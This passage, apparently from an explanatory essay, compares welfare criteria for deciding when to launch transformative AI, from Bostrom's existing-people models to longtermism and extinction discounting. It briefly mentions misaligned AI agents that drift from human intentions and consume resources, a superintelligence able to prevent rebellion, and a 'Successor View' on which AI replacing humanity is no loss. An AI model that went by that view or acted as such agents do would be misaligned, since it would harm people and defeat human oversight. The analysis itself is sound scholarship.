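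The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten received it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97% to 77%. The models also treat death as the worst possible result, but a badly controlled AI, or the people controlling it, might leave survivors in lasting misery, and that possibility would lower every limit. But Bostrom points out that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

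### What living people want for others

A criterion limited to existing people could still count what those people want for others. Bostrom's models mostly count quality-adjusted years of life. Critics on LessWrong objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but he thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake while the grandchild wants an earlier one for the grandparent's. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had put off and might never write.

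The cancelling works only among people who are alive now. Someone who hopes to have descendants, or wants human civilisation to continue, has a reason to wait, and no unborn person has an opposite wish to cancel it. Whether this matters depends on how strong such wishes are. As evidence that they are strong, one side in the discussion cited climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for centuries. The other side cited falling birth rates, rising emissions and a survey in which participants, asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend much more on present citizens than on future ones. This evidence suggests that most people care less about distant generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care at all.

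Even modest concern for later generations would delay the launch considerably. Suppose, as one reader proposed, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the main example, they would then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%. The extra delay reduces life expectancy by only a tenth because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it.

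The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the models describe what people want even for themselves. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but such people would be far from Bostrom's assumptions. To refuse a 20% risk of death in exchange for 1,400 years of life instead of 40, a person would have to value life in proportion to its length in years raised to a power of about 0.06, rather than 0.74. Either the extra centuries are worth almost nothing to such a person, or something other than lifespan matters to them. The health studies concern lifespans of ordinary length, so we cannot use them to determine which is true.

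Another reader focused on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths horrifying, though they would be better for later generations because someone would survive to have children. Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. He added that a lottery with equal chances would still leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which many egalitarians would oppose.

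One critic argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. With 40 years of life to lose and 1,400 to gain, they would have accepted any project with more than about a 3% chance of success. If one of those generations had gambled at those odds, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

### Consent and the use of the paper

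Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does so. Without that support, he argues, a launch would impose a gamble on people who may not want it, in the name of their own good.

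A LessWrong reader similarly argued that the planner in the surgery comparison seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also expects that the decision about AI will be made through processes that are not fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push them. These are reasons to do the calculation, but they don't give anyone the right to act on it.

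Häggström worries that policymakers will act on Bostrom's analysis despite its caveats. He says that the caveats let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that the paper still encourages, and that researchers are responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. Bostrom has conceded to another critic that people might well quote the paper loosely. He defends his approach by saying that philosophers normally work out what a single moral position implies, and that several of his earlier papers did this for the view that counts all future people.

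A worldwide vote would answer part of Häggström's objection, since people could give their children, their fears and humanity's survival whatever weight they liked. But only people alive now could vote, so future generations would still count only as much as the voters cared about them.

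## Criteria that let the far future decide

Other welfare criteria give people alive now little or no influence on the decision. The long-run average and lim inf ignore any finite number of generations. The total view counts everyone equally, but a large enough future population can outweigh the present one.

### Sacrifices that count for nothing

Suppose the planner in the running example can choose a harsher form of waiting. The first ten generations, covering 300 years, have a wellbeing of 0.1, perhaps because governments put most of the economy into making the launch safe. Every later generation then has an expected wellbeing of 0.860 instead of 0.855. That would correspond to cutting the risk of failure from 5% to about 4.4%.

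The long-run average and lim inf both rank the harsher policy higher, because 0.860 is more than 0.855. Under both criteria, any permanent gain, however small, outweighs any temporary sacrifice, however long. Temporary benefits do not affect the ranking either, so a free cure that relieved pain for the next 1,000 generations and then stopped working would not raise a policy's score.

Chichilnisky notes that game theorists often use the long-run average when the same players meet repeatedly. A bad start matters little to a player who will also enjoy the endless later rounds, but the first ten generations would not live to benefit from what comes later.

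Following such a criterion can also defeat its own purpose. After 300 years at 0.1, the planner might get a similar offer of ten more generations at 0.1 in exchange for a slightly higher level afterwards. Accepting would raise the long-run average, and so would accepting the next offer. But a planner who always accepted would keep everyone at 0.1 forever, so the long-run average would be 0.1.

### Equal weight in a very large population

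The total view does count the ten generations' loss. Compared with ordinary waiting, the first generation loses 0.4 and the next nine lose 0.755 each, for a total loss of 7.195. Each later generation gains 0.005. If humanity lasts 1,000 generations, these gains total 4.95, which is less than the loss, so the harsher policy ranks lower. It ranks higher only if humanity lasts more than 1,449 generations, or about 43,500 years.

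If the future is finite, the total view is not a dictatorship of the future, but it can rank options as if it were one. The loss to present people needed to change a ranking grows with the number of future people. Because wellbeing has a lower limit, even the largest possible loss to present people may be too small to change the ranking.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth, lasts a million years like a typical mammal species and has ten billion people per century, the number is about 10¹⁴, or 12,500 for each person alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.008 percentage points would then count for as much as saving all eight billion people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, because they give some credence to space settlement and conscious digital minds. On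 that estimate, a reduction of less than a trillionth of a percentage point would count for as much.

*Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics of humans and AI, quotes an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which they wrote that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". A discounted sum of welfare gives distant generations much the same role.

### Why large numbers favour safety over speed

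A huge future might seem a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives are lost if humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that, with advanced technology, each star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions, each century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. If there were only biological people, ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives per second.

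Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who hold the total view should prioritize safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5%, as in the running example, would justify waiting about 158 million years if nothing else could end humanity in the meantime.

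Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but writers now often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page of the same name.

### When to launch on the total view

Other dangers could end humanity during the wait, so waiting for millions of years is not optimal under the total view. Bostrom's 2026 launch rule can account for this if humanity's yearly chance of extinction replaces each person's chance of death. Suppose this yearly chance is 0.1% and a successful launch removes it. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch when that risk reaches 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, instead of the 19% that is best for people alive now. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait grows from about 9.5 years to about 39.

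The 0.1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would survive at least 87,000 more years if it faced only natural risks, which implies a hazard of about 0.001% a year. Wars, engineered pandemics and other human-caused dangers would raise the hazard.

| Danger during the wait | Yearly hazard | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
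|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death (existing-people criterion) | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Extinction, high estimate | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Extinction, main case | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Extinction, low estimate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |
| Extinction from natural causes only | 0.001% | 0.01% | 84 years |

In the main case, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving if the launch is immediate, 80% if it comes after 9.5 years and 95% if it comes after 39. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, choosing the longer wait over the shorter one would reduce the average life expectancy of people alive now from about 900 years to 545. For eight billion people, that is a loss of 2.8 trillion years of life. But if the future would contain 10¹⁴ people, each living only 70 years, raising the chance of survival by 15 percentage points adds about 1,000 trillion expected years of life. The total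 view therefore favours the longer wait even on the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates.

The rule assumes that AI would protect humanity from all other dangers. If a successful launch left those dangers unchanged and only raised wellbeing from 0.5 to 0.9, the planner should wait 47 years, until the risk was about 0.4%. Pure time preference shortens the wait. If a launch produced the same rise in wellbeing and also removed the other dangers, a discount rate of 1% a year would raise the acceptable risk to about 5% and cut the wait to 23 years.

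The speed of safety work matters more than any of this. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, people alive now would do best with an immediate launch at 50% risk, while the total view would favour waiting 118 years. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) considers a scenario based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, in which a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. Gan models a continuing danger, so the figure applies only roughly to a single launch. But if the launch risk fell that fast, the wait would be 1.4 years under the existing-people criterion and 2.5 years under the total view, a difference of about a year.

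### Spending on safety

Greaves and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to money. They define strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, starting perhaps a century from now. More precisely, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and produces most of its benefits in the far future.

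To test this, they compare ways of spending $100. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that chance by 1% of its value, which is an absolute reduction of at least one in 100,000. The table gives the number of lives that $100 saves or adds on average.

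| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bed nets on all three estimates of the future population, though it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill base the asteroid figure on a survey of the sky, but say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety work. They wrote in 2021, when few people worked on AI safety, and they are unsure whether their view would still hold if the world already spent a great deal on the far future.

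A lower estimate of AI risk would weaken the case further. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists see AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk also count against longtermism. Those doubts would make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. On the 10¹⁴ estimate, however, bed nets would do as much good only if the risk or the effect of spending were 4,000 times smaller.

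Many critics have a simpler objection, that the view is clearly false once someone rejects utilitarianism, the total view or expected value. Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* cites eleven publications that treat it this way. Greaves and MacAskill reply that risk aversion strengthens the case, since the spending is meant to prevent catastrophes. They accept that someone with a person-affecting view may see little value in preventing extinction. But AI might instead leave a large population under a permanent dictator or a badly designed system, and most theories of population ethics favour making those lives better. They also accept that even modest pure time preference would defeat their argument.

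### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Expected value can favour gambles that almost always fail. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between certainly saving 1,000 people and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Many people think that saving the 1,000 must at least be permissible. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

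Their main reply comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. They describe a series of gambles that starts with a sure benefit, where each gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far larger prize. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble, with a tiny chance of winning, is better than the sure benefit. Anyone who denies this and ranks gambles consistently must hold that, at some step, no prize is large enough to make up for a minute loss of probability. That is also hard to believe, so the example shows a problem with expected value but doesn't show that another theory avoids a similar one.

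Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities may not be so small. People wear helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death, and a society that spent $1 billion on AI safety might have a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times as high. The objection has more force for a single donor of $10,000, who might change the risk by only one in ten billion.

This objection is weak against waiting to launch. In the main case, the risk falls from 2.5% to 1% during the last nine years of the wait, and people regularly act on chances of that size. The bet on the size of the future is more doubtful, since a 0.01% credence that humanity will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total. But the total view still favours the 39-year wait with an estimate of 10¹⁴ people, which ignores space settlement and digital minds.

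### Effects that nobody can predict

Most attempts to change the distant future probably fade or have unforeseen results. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. People today may be overlooking something equally important.

They answer that some changes last. Extinction is permanent, and if humanity survives, it may do so for a very long time. An action that affects whether humanity survives the next few decades can therefore affect the far future without relying on a chain of events lasting thousands of years. They think rule by a superintelligence could also last, since it would not age, could copy itself and could prevent rebellion. They argue that rejecting their conclusion about AI safety requires combining several very low estimates: 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001%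 risk of catastrophe and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that risk. They consider that combination unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious.

With a planned delay, even the near-term effects are uncertain, and a pause might not make AI safer. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it might bring sudden advances that were more dangerous than steady progress. A government powerful enough to enforce the pause might also become totalitarian, which could be permanent too. The total view gives great weight to safety, but it doesn't settle whether a particular pause would increase it.

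### How much the present can be asked to give up

*Eigenism* objects that utilitarian arithmetic seems to require sacrificing the urgent needs of people alive today for even a tiny reduction in risk to vast, speculative populations. The total view sets no limit on such sacrifices. If humanity lasts 50,000 years, the total view justifies holding the first ten generations at 0.1.

Greaves and MacAskill separate the value of outcomes from what people are obliged to do. They argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose an option close to the best, as long as it requires comparatively little personal sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule. This view allows for absolute prohibitions and for an upper limit on how much people can be obliged to sacrifice. They think that rich societies are nowhere near any plausible limit. They also deny that their view justifies atrocities,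 partly because there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve the same long-term good. For example, they say that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

Some philosophers object that small benefits to very many people should not outweigh a grave loss to one. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. That one decision hardly changed anyone else's prospects, yet many would say the Briton had a duty to fight. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody in the example gives up the chance to save many identified people.

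The reply that the sacrifices are modest suits decisions about charity and careers better than a 39-year delay in launching transformative AI. On Bostrom's assumptions, that delay would shorten the life expectancy of the average person alive now by about 350 years. A limit on how much present people must sacrifice might well rule it out. But a failed launch would kill people, whereas a delay would only fail to save them, so anyone who thinks killing is worse has a reason to wait that does not depend on the size of the future.

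### If AI systems count as successors

So far, a failed launch has counted as the end of everything valuable. That changes if the AI systems left behind have wellbeing of their own. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, represent this with an identity parameter, λ, in a formula for total welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

C is human consumption and U(C) is its value to people. X, which the economists call a resource leak, is the unchecked output of AI agents that have drifted from human intentions. It uses up real resources, and V(X) is its value if the agents count. At λ = 0, the "Parasite View", the leak is pure waste. At λ = 1, the "Successor View", AI systems are humanity's descendants and the transfer is an inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to zero without making the outcome worse, if V(X) were high enough. The formula discounts wellbeing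 at the rate r, so if wellbeing has a ceiling, the formula is a dictatorship of the present for any λ. The total view would set r to zero.

In the running example, suppose that AI lives after a failed launch would go as well as human lives after a successful one, at 0.9, and that the two populations would be the same size. Launching now gives each later generation 0.72 + 0.18λ, and waiting gives 0.855 + 0.045λ, so the advantage of waiting is 0.135 × (1 − λ). At λ = 1 this advantage disappears, and the planner should launch at once even though a failure kills everyone alive, because either kind of mind would have 0.9 from the start.

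The launch rule changes in the same way. A failure destroys only the fraction 1 − λ of the future, so the planner divides the 1% limit by that fraction.

| Weight on AI successors (λ) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39 years |
| 0.5 | 2% | 32 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 16 years |
| 1 | Any level | None |

Population size could matter more than λ. In the estimates Greaves and MacAskill use, Earth could support 10,000 times as many digital lives as biological ones. If only a failed launch led to such a population, and its members lived well, a λ above 1/10,000 would make failure better than success. But a successful launch might also create digital minds, and then failure would have no advantage in numbers. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants among future people and still favour safety work, because a ruling AI's goals would largely determine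 how well everyone lived, including other AI systems.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that enhancing human abilities might make it unnecessary to choose λ, because people would still be able to check and direct the systems they build. They also suggest that advanced AI and enhanced humans might come to agree about the world, but note that a shared understanding of physics does not guarantee shared goals.

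The choice of λ does not determine whether AI systems have any wellbeing to count. An agent's use of electricity and computing power is not evidence that its existence is good for it. If the systems feel nothing, V is zero and the Successor View leads to the same conclusion as the Parasite View. If they suffer, counting them strengthens the case for waiting. If V were −0.9 instead of 0.9, with λ = 1 and equal populations, each later generation's gain from waiting would double, from 0.135 to 0.27.

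## What the risk of extinction does to each criterion

A planner who counts every life equally still has a reason to give distant generations less weight, because those generations may never exist. Suppose humanity faces a constant hazard rate h, and each year that it survives has a wellbeing of u. The chance of reaching year t is e^(−ht), so the expected total is

∫ u × e^(−ht) dt = u/h

An undiscounted future is worth 100 years of present wellbeing if the extinction hazard h is 1% a year, and 1,000 years if h is 0.1%. A planner who expected no extinction but discounted wellbeing at the rate h would get the same totals.

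The 0.1% that Stern used in the Ramsey formula is such a hazard. It is his estimate of the yearly chance of extinction and includes no discount for impatience. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that this rate implies about a 90% chance of surviving a century, less than 1% of surviving 5,000 years, and less than one in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. Natural dangers alone would justify a much smaller discount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the chance of these dangers ending humanity is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, wellbeing 1,000 years from now keeps 99.9% of its weight.

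In the running example, suppose that dangers other than AI threaten humanity equally under every policy. The threshold for launching is then the same as for pure time preference, so a planner with no pure time preference should launch now only if the hazard exceeds about 1.6% a year. At that rate, humanity has only a 20% chance of surviving the next century. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, the later generations together have 33 times the weight of the first, far more than the 1.63 times required to justify waiting. A planner who also discounts for time alone should add the two rates, so a 1% discount rate and a 0.7% hazard together favour launching.

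The risk of extinction hardly changes what the existing-people criterion recommends, because existing people already face a much larger risk of dying. If an extra extinction risk of 0.1% a year lasted until the launch, the risk at which Bostrom's average person should launch would rise only from 19.4% to 20.1%.

Extinction risk also limits how much people alive now must sacrifice under the total view. The harsher form of waiting kept ten generations at 0.1 to raise all later ones by 0.005, and it ranked higher if humanity lasted more than 1,449 generations. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, however, the expected loss of about 6.3 exceeds the expected gain of about 0.12.

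### Extinction discounting

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern call this method extinction discounting. Their formula multiplies each generation's total wellbeing by the probability σₜ that the generation comes to exist, and then adds up the results:

W = σ₁U₁ + σ₂U₂ + σ₃U₃ + …

The formula counts a person who never exists as zero. It allows policies to change the size of each generation, as long as the expected total number of people is finite. If the extinction hazard were 0.1% a year and the population grew by 0.2% a year forever, the expected number would be infinite.

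The formula treats the survival probabilities as fixed, and a fixed discount rate gives the wrong answer when a policy changes them. Suppose a safety programme permanently cuts the annual extinction risk from 1% to 0.5%. The expected future doubles from 100 years of wellbeing to 200. A planner who kept discounting at 1% would see no benefit, because the programme doesn't change the wellbeing of each surviving generation.

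The opposite mistake is to count the same risk twice. The 0.72 for LAUNCH NOW already includes the 20% risk of failure, so the planner should not also add that risk to the discount rate.

### When a long-run criterion cannot choose

Under any constant hazard, however small, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Expected wellbeing therefore falls towards zero under every policy, and so does its long-run average. LAUNCH NOW, WAIT and NEVER all score zero on the long-run average, so the criterion that previously ranked policies by the far future alone now ranks them equally. In Chichilnisky's mixture, only the discounted part still affects the ranking.

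Several other criteria fail if people who never exist count as having zero wellbeing. The lim inf of expected wellbeing is zero under every policy. Maximin ranks all three policies equally because later generations' expected wellbeing comes arbitrarily close to zero. No policy meets the basic needs criterion, because none keeps expected wellbeing above a positive minimum forever. A maximin planner could avoid the tie by comparing only generations that live, but would then treat extinction as harmless to everyone it prevented from existing.

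These criteria can distinguish between options again only if the hazard, meaning the yearly risk of extinction, falls fast enough. The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), where X is the hazard summed over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call X cumulative risk. The probability is above zero only if X is finite. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every century, X is about 1.44 and the chance of surviving forever is 24%.

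If the annual risk of extinction falls too slowly, the chance of survival still shrinks towards zero over time. For example, a risk of 1/(100 + t) in year t starts at 1% and falls to 0.1% after 900 years, but the chance of surviving those 900 years is only 10%. The chance of surviving 9,900 years is 1%.

Many people who worry about AI believe that the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for a period in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. AI could cause such a period, but it could also end it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests in *x-risk agnosticism* that a safely aligned AI might detect and stop threats much better than today's police can.

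The table shows the long-run average for each policy when a successful launch does or does not end the other dangers.

| Other dangers | LAUNCH NOW | WAIT | NEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.855 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% a year forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% a year until a successful launch | 0.72 | 0.830 | 0 |
| 1% a year until a successful launch | 0.72 | 0.633 | 0 |

If a launch makes humanity permanently safe, the long-run average favours waiting only while the extinction risk from other dangers stays below about 0.57% a year. Above that rate, the risk of extinction during the 30-year wait outweighs the benefit of a safer launch. NEVER scores zero because the other dangers then continue forever.

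The prospect of permanent safety can determine the ranking even if the planner thinks it is unlikely. Suppose the planner gives 5% credence to the third row and 95% to the second. Every score in the third row shrinks to a twentieth, and the second row adds nothing, so the ranking is the same as if the third row were certain. A long-run criterion therefore gives no weight to any scenario in which humanity eventually dies out, even when such scenarios are much more probable than permanent safety.

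### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. In their model, impatience comes only from the yearly chance that humanity dies out (M) and the yearly chance that a person dies for some other reason (m).

A selfish person enjoys consumption in year t only if they survive both hazards t times. Each year's weight is therefore (1 − M)(1 − m) times the previous year's, and this person doesn't care whether they die of a heart attack or in human extinction.

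For someone who cares equally about every member of a family line, or dynasty, the two hazards differ because births can replace members who die, but not after extinction. With births at a yearly rate b, the yearly factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If the population is constant, births and deaths cancel and only 1 − M remains. A social planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing has the same factor in the long run.

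The "selfish gene" perspective, named after Richard Dawkins's book, falls between these cases. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not make up for one death. Growiec and Prettner represent this by raising 1 + b to a power α between 0 and 1. With a constant population, the yearly factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1−α).

The table illustrates the three perspectives with a constant population, a death rate of 2% a year and an α of one half.

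| Perspective | Discount rate if M is 0.1% | Discount rate if M is 1% | Value of the future, in years of present wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1% | 3.0% | Falls from 48 to 34 |
| Selfish gene | 1.1% | 2.0% | Falls from 91 to 50 |
| Dynasty or social planner | 0.1% | 1.0% | Falls from 1,000 to 100 |

The risk of extinction raises the discount rate by about 0.9 percentage points in every row, but the future loses the most value for those who care most about their descendants. A parent with a terminal illness still has a reason to save for a child, but loses that reason if they expect everyone to die, including the child.

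The prospect of extinction raises the discount rate only if the date is uncertain. Growiec and Prettner show that if everyone knew the date in advance, the discount rate until then would reflect only individual mortality. People who knew that the world would end in 2150 would have no new reason to prefer consumption in 2040 to consumption in 2050.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future at an average of about 33% a year, and economic models usually assume about 5%. Adding a percentage point to the 33% rate would hardly matter, but adding it to the 5% rate would cut the value of a constant future from 20 times its annual value to about 17 times.

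### Standing dangers and one-off dangers

The model of the paradox contains no spending on prevention. Growiec and Prettner infer from the higher discount rate that people would spend less on it, though they allow that people might approve a measure they believed would lower the risk. But the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk, so this exception covers nearly every case that matters. Testing the paradox requires a model in which spending on prevention lowers the risk.

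Take a standing hazard, one that recurs every year. A permanent cut by a fraction f raises the value of the future from u/h to u/((1 − f)h), a gain of

(u/h) × f/(1 − f)

A higher h shrinks the gain, as the paradox predicts. If the danger is instead a one-off risk p, the same proportional cut adds f × p × V, where V is the value of the future after the danger has passed. This gain rises with p. The table shows the value of halving each kind of danger, in years of present wellbeing, with V set at 1,000 years.

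| Danger | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing hazard, halved permanently | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Standing hazard, halved for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-off risk, halved | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Even for a standing hazard, the paradox depends on whether people make the sacrifice once or every year. The falling values in the first row are upper limits on a single sacrifice at the start. If the sacrifice recurs every year, a planner would give up as much as half of each year's wellbeing to halve the hazard, whether it is 0.1% or 10%, because halving it doubles the expected length of the future in either case.

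The paradox is more robust for investments that do not change the risk of extinction. A sea wall that protects people 100 years from now keeps 90% of its value if the annual extinction risk is 0.1%, and 37% if the risk is 1%. One danger can also reduce the value of preventing another. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone next year, preventing a pandemic the year after is worth a fifth less.

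A launch of transformative AI is closer to a one-off risk. In the running example, accounting for the 20% risk multiplies the value of everything after the launch by 0.8 once, with no further reduction each year. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models competition between AI firms, also ties the danger to the technology's arrival. Even selfish people have a strong motive to pay to reduce such a risk. According to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, the main selfish case in Charles Jones's model justifies spending more than 8% of GDP on this.

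The one-off description is wrong if each new generation of AI brings another risk of extinction. A 20% risk every 30 years, repeated forever, equals a constant hazard of about 0.74% a year. Criminals or governments could also misuse AI in any year after a successful launch. A planner should therefore treat the first launch as a one-off risk and include any lasting dangers in V. Making the launch safe is then worth less the more dangerous the world remains afterwards.

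### Whether pessimism lowers the value of prevention

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a conclusion similar to the paradox without assuming impatience. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts expected value and the total view, and argues that people who think extinction is likely should value its prevention less than they do. He starts with a simple model where each century has value v and extinction risk r. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

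Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth only one century, because next century's risk remains. An action that removes a fixed number of percentage points from this century's risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

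Even if the value of each century grows faster, cutting extinction risk by a given fraction is still worth less on a pessimist's high estimate of the risk. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the first century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%.

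The argument greatly weakens Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety but doesn't defeat it. Their lowest estimate was that spending on AI safety saves about 100 lives per $100. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and ten billion people live in each century, the same cut in risk would save about 0.05 lives per $100, still twice as many as bed nets save. If AI caused all of that risk and $1 billion reduced it from 20% to 19.8% this century, $100 would save about ten lives.

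Thorstad finds that pessimists about extinction risk can best defend the very high value of prevention by assuming a short "time of perils", after which the risk falls. He compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

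Whether pessimism lowers the value of prevention also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk later falls to 0.1% per century, then by his formula a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth the following number of centuries.

| Length of the danger | Present risk of 2% per century | Present risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 |
| 2 centuries | 2.0 | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 1.7 | 2.8 |
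| 20 centuries | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Forever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts one or two centuries, the pessimist has eight to ten times as much reason to act as the optimist. The main term in the formula is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk of extinction per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries. This term is largest when r is 1/N, so raising the estimated risk above 20% lowers the value of prevention only if the danger lasts more than about five centuries.

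Thorstad doubts that the high risk of extinction will be short-lived. He considers three reasons to expect it to fall. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little explanation of how this would reduce the risk so much. The second is that richer societies will buy more safety. He replies that the main dangers come from technology itself and that governments may not spend wisely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose earlier work he was criticising, think their newer model avoids the objection about technology. The third reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids, but he thinks a superintelligence able to control the Earth would have little trouble overcoming a few colonists on Mars.

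In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This possibility matters most for a decision about launching AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes it central, on the grounds that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once if it survives, and that a benign superintelligence might remove the other dangers. The essay gives a subjective chance of 5 to 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

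It also objects to using a single known hazard. Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If a planner finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, compared with less than one in 22,000 at Stern's rate. The expected future is then 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower estimate.

Chappell makes the same point about the time of perils. A planner should spread credence over several models, and a small credence in a very long future may be enough to make prevention valuable. Suppose the risk of extinction is now 20% per century, and the planner gives a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and a 99% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 160 expected centuries in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The unlikely case contributes 1.6 centuries to the average, about 16 times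 as much as the likely one.

Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a 2025 blog post, that nobody is entitled to the 1% without evidence. The time-of-perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is high now, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. He did not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even one in 100,000. He added that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. Chappell replied that such scenarios are far less credible than a time of perils, and that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works.

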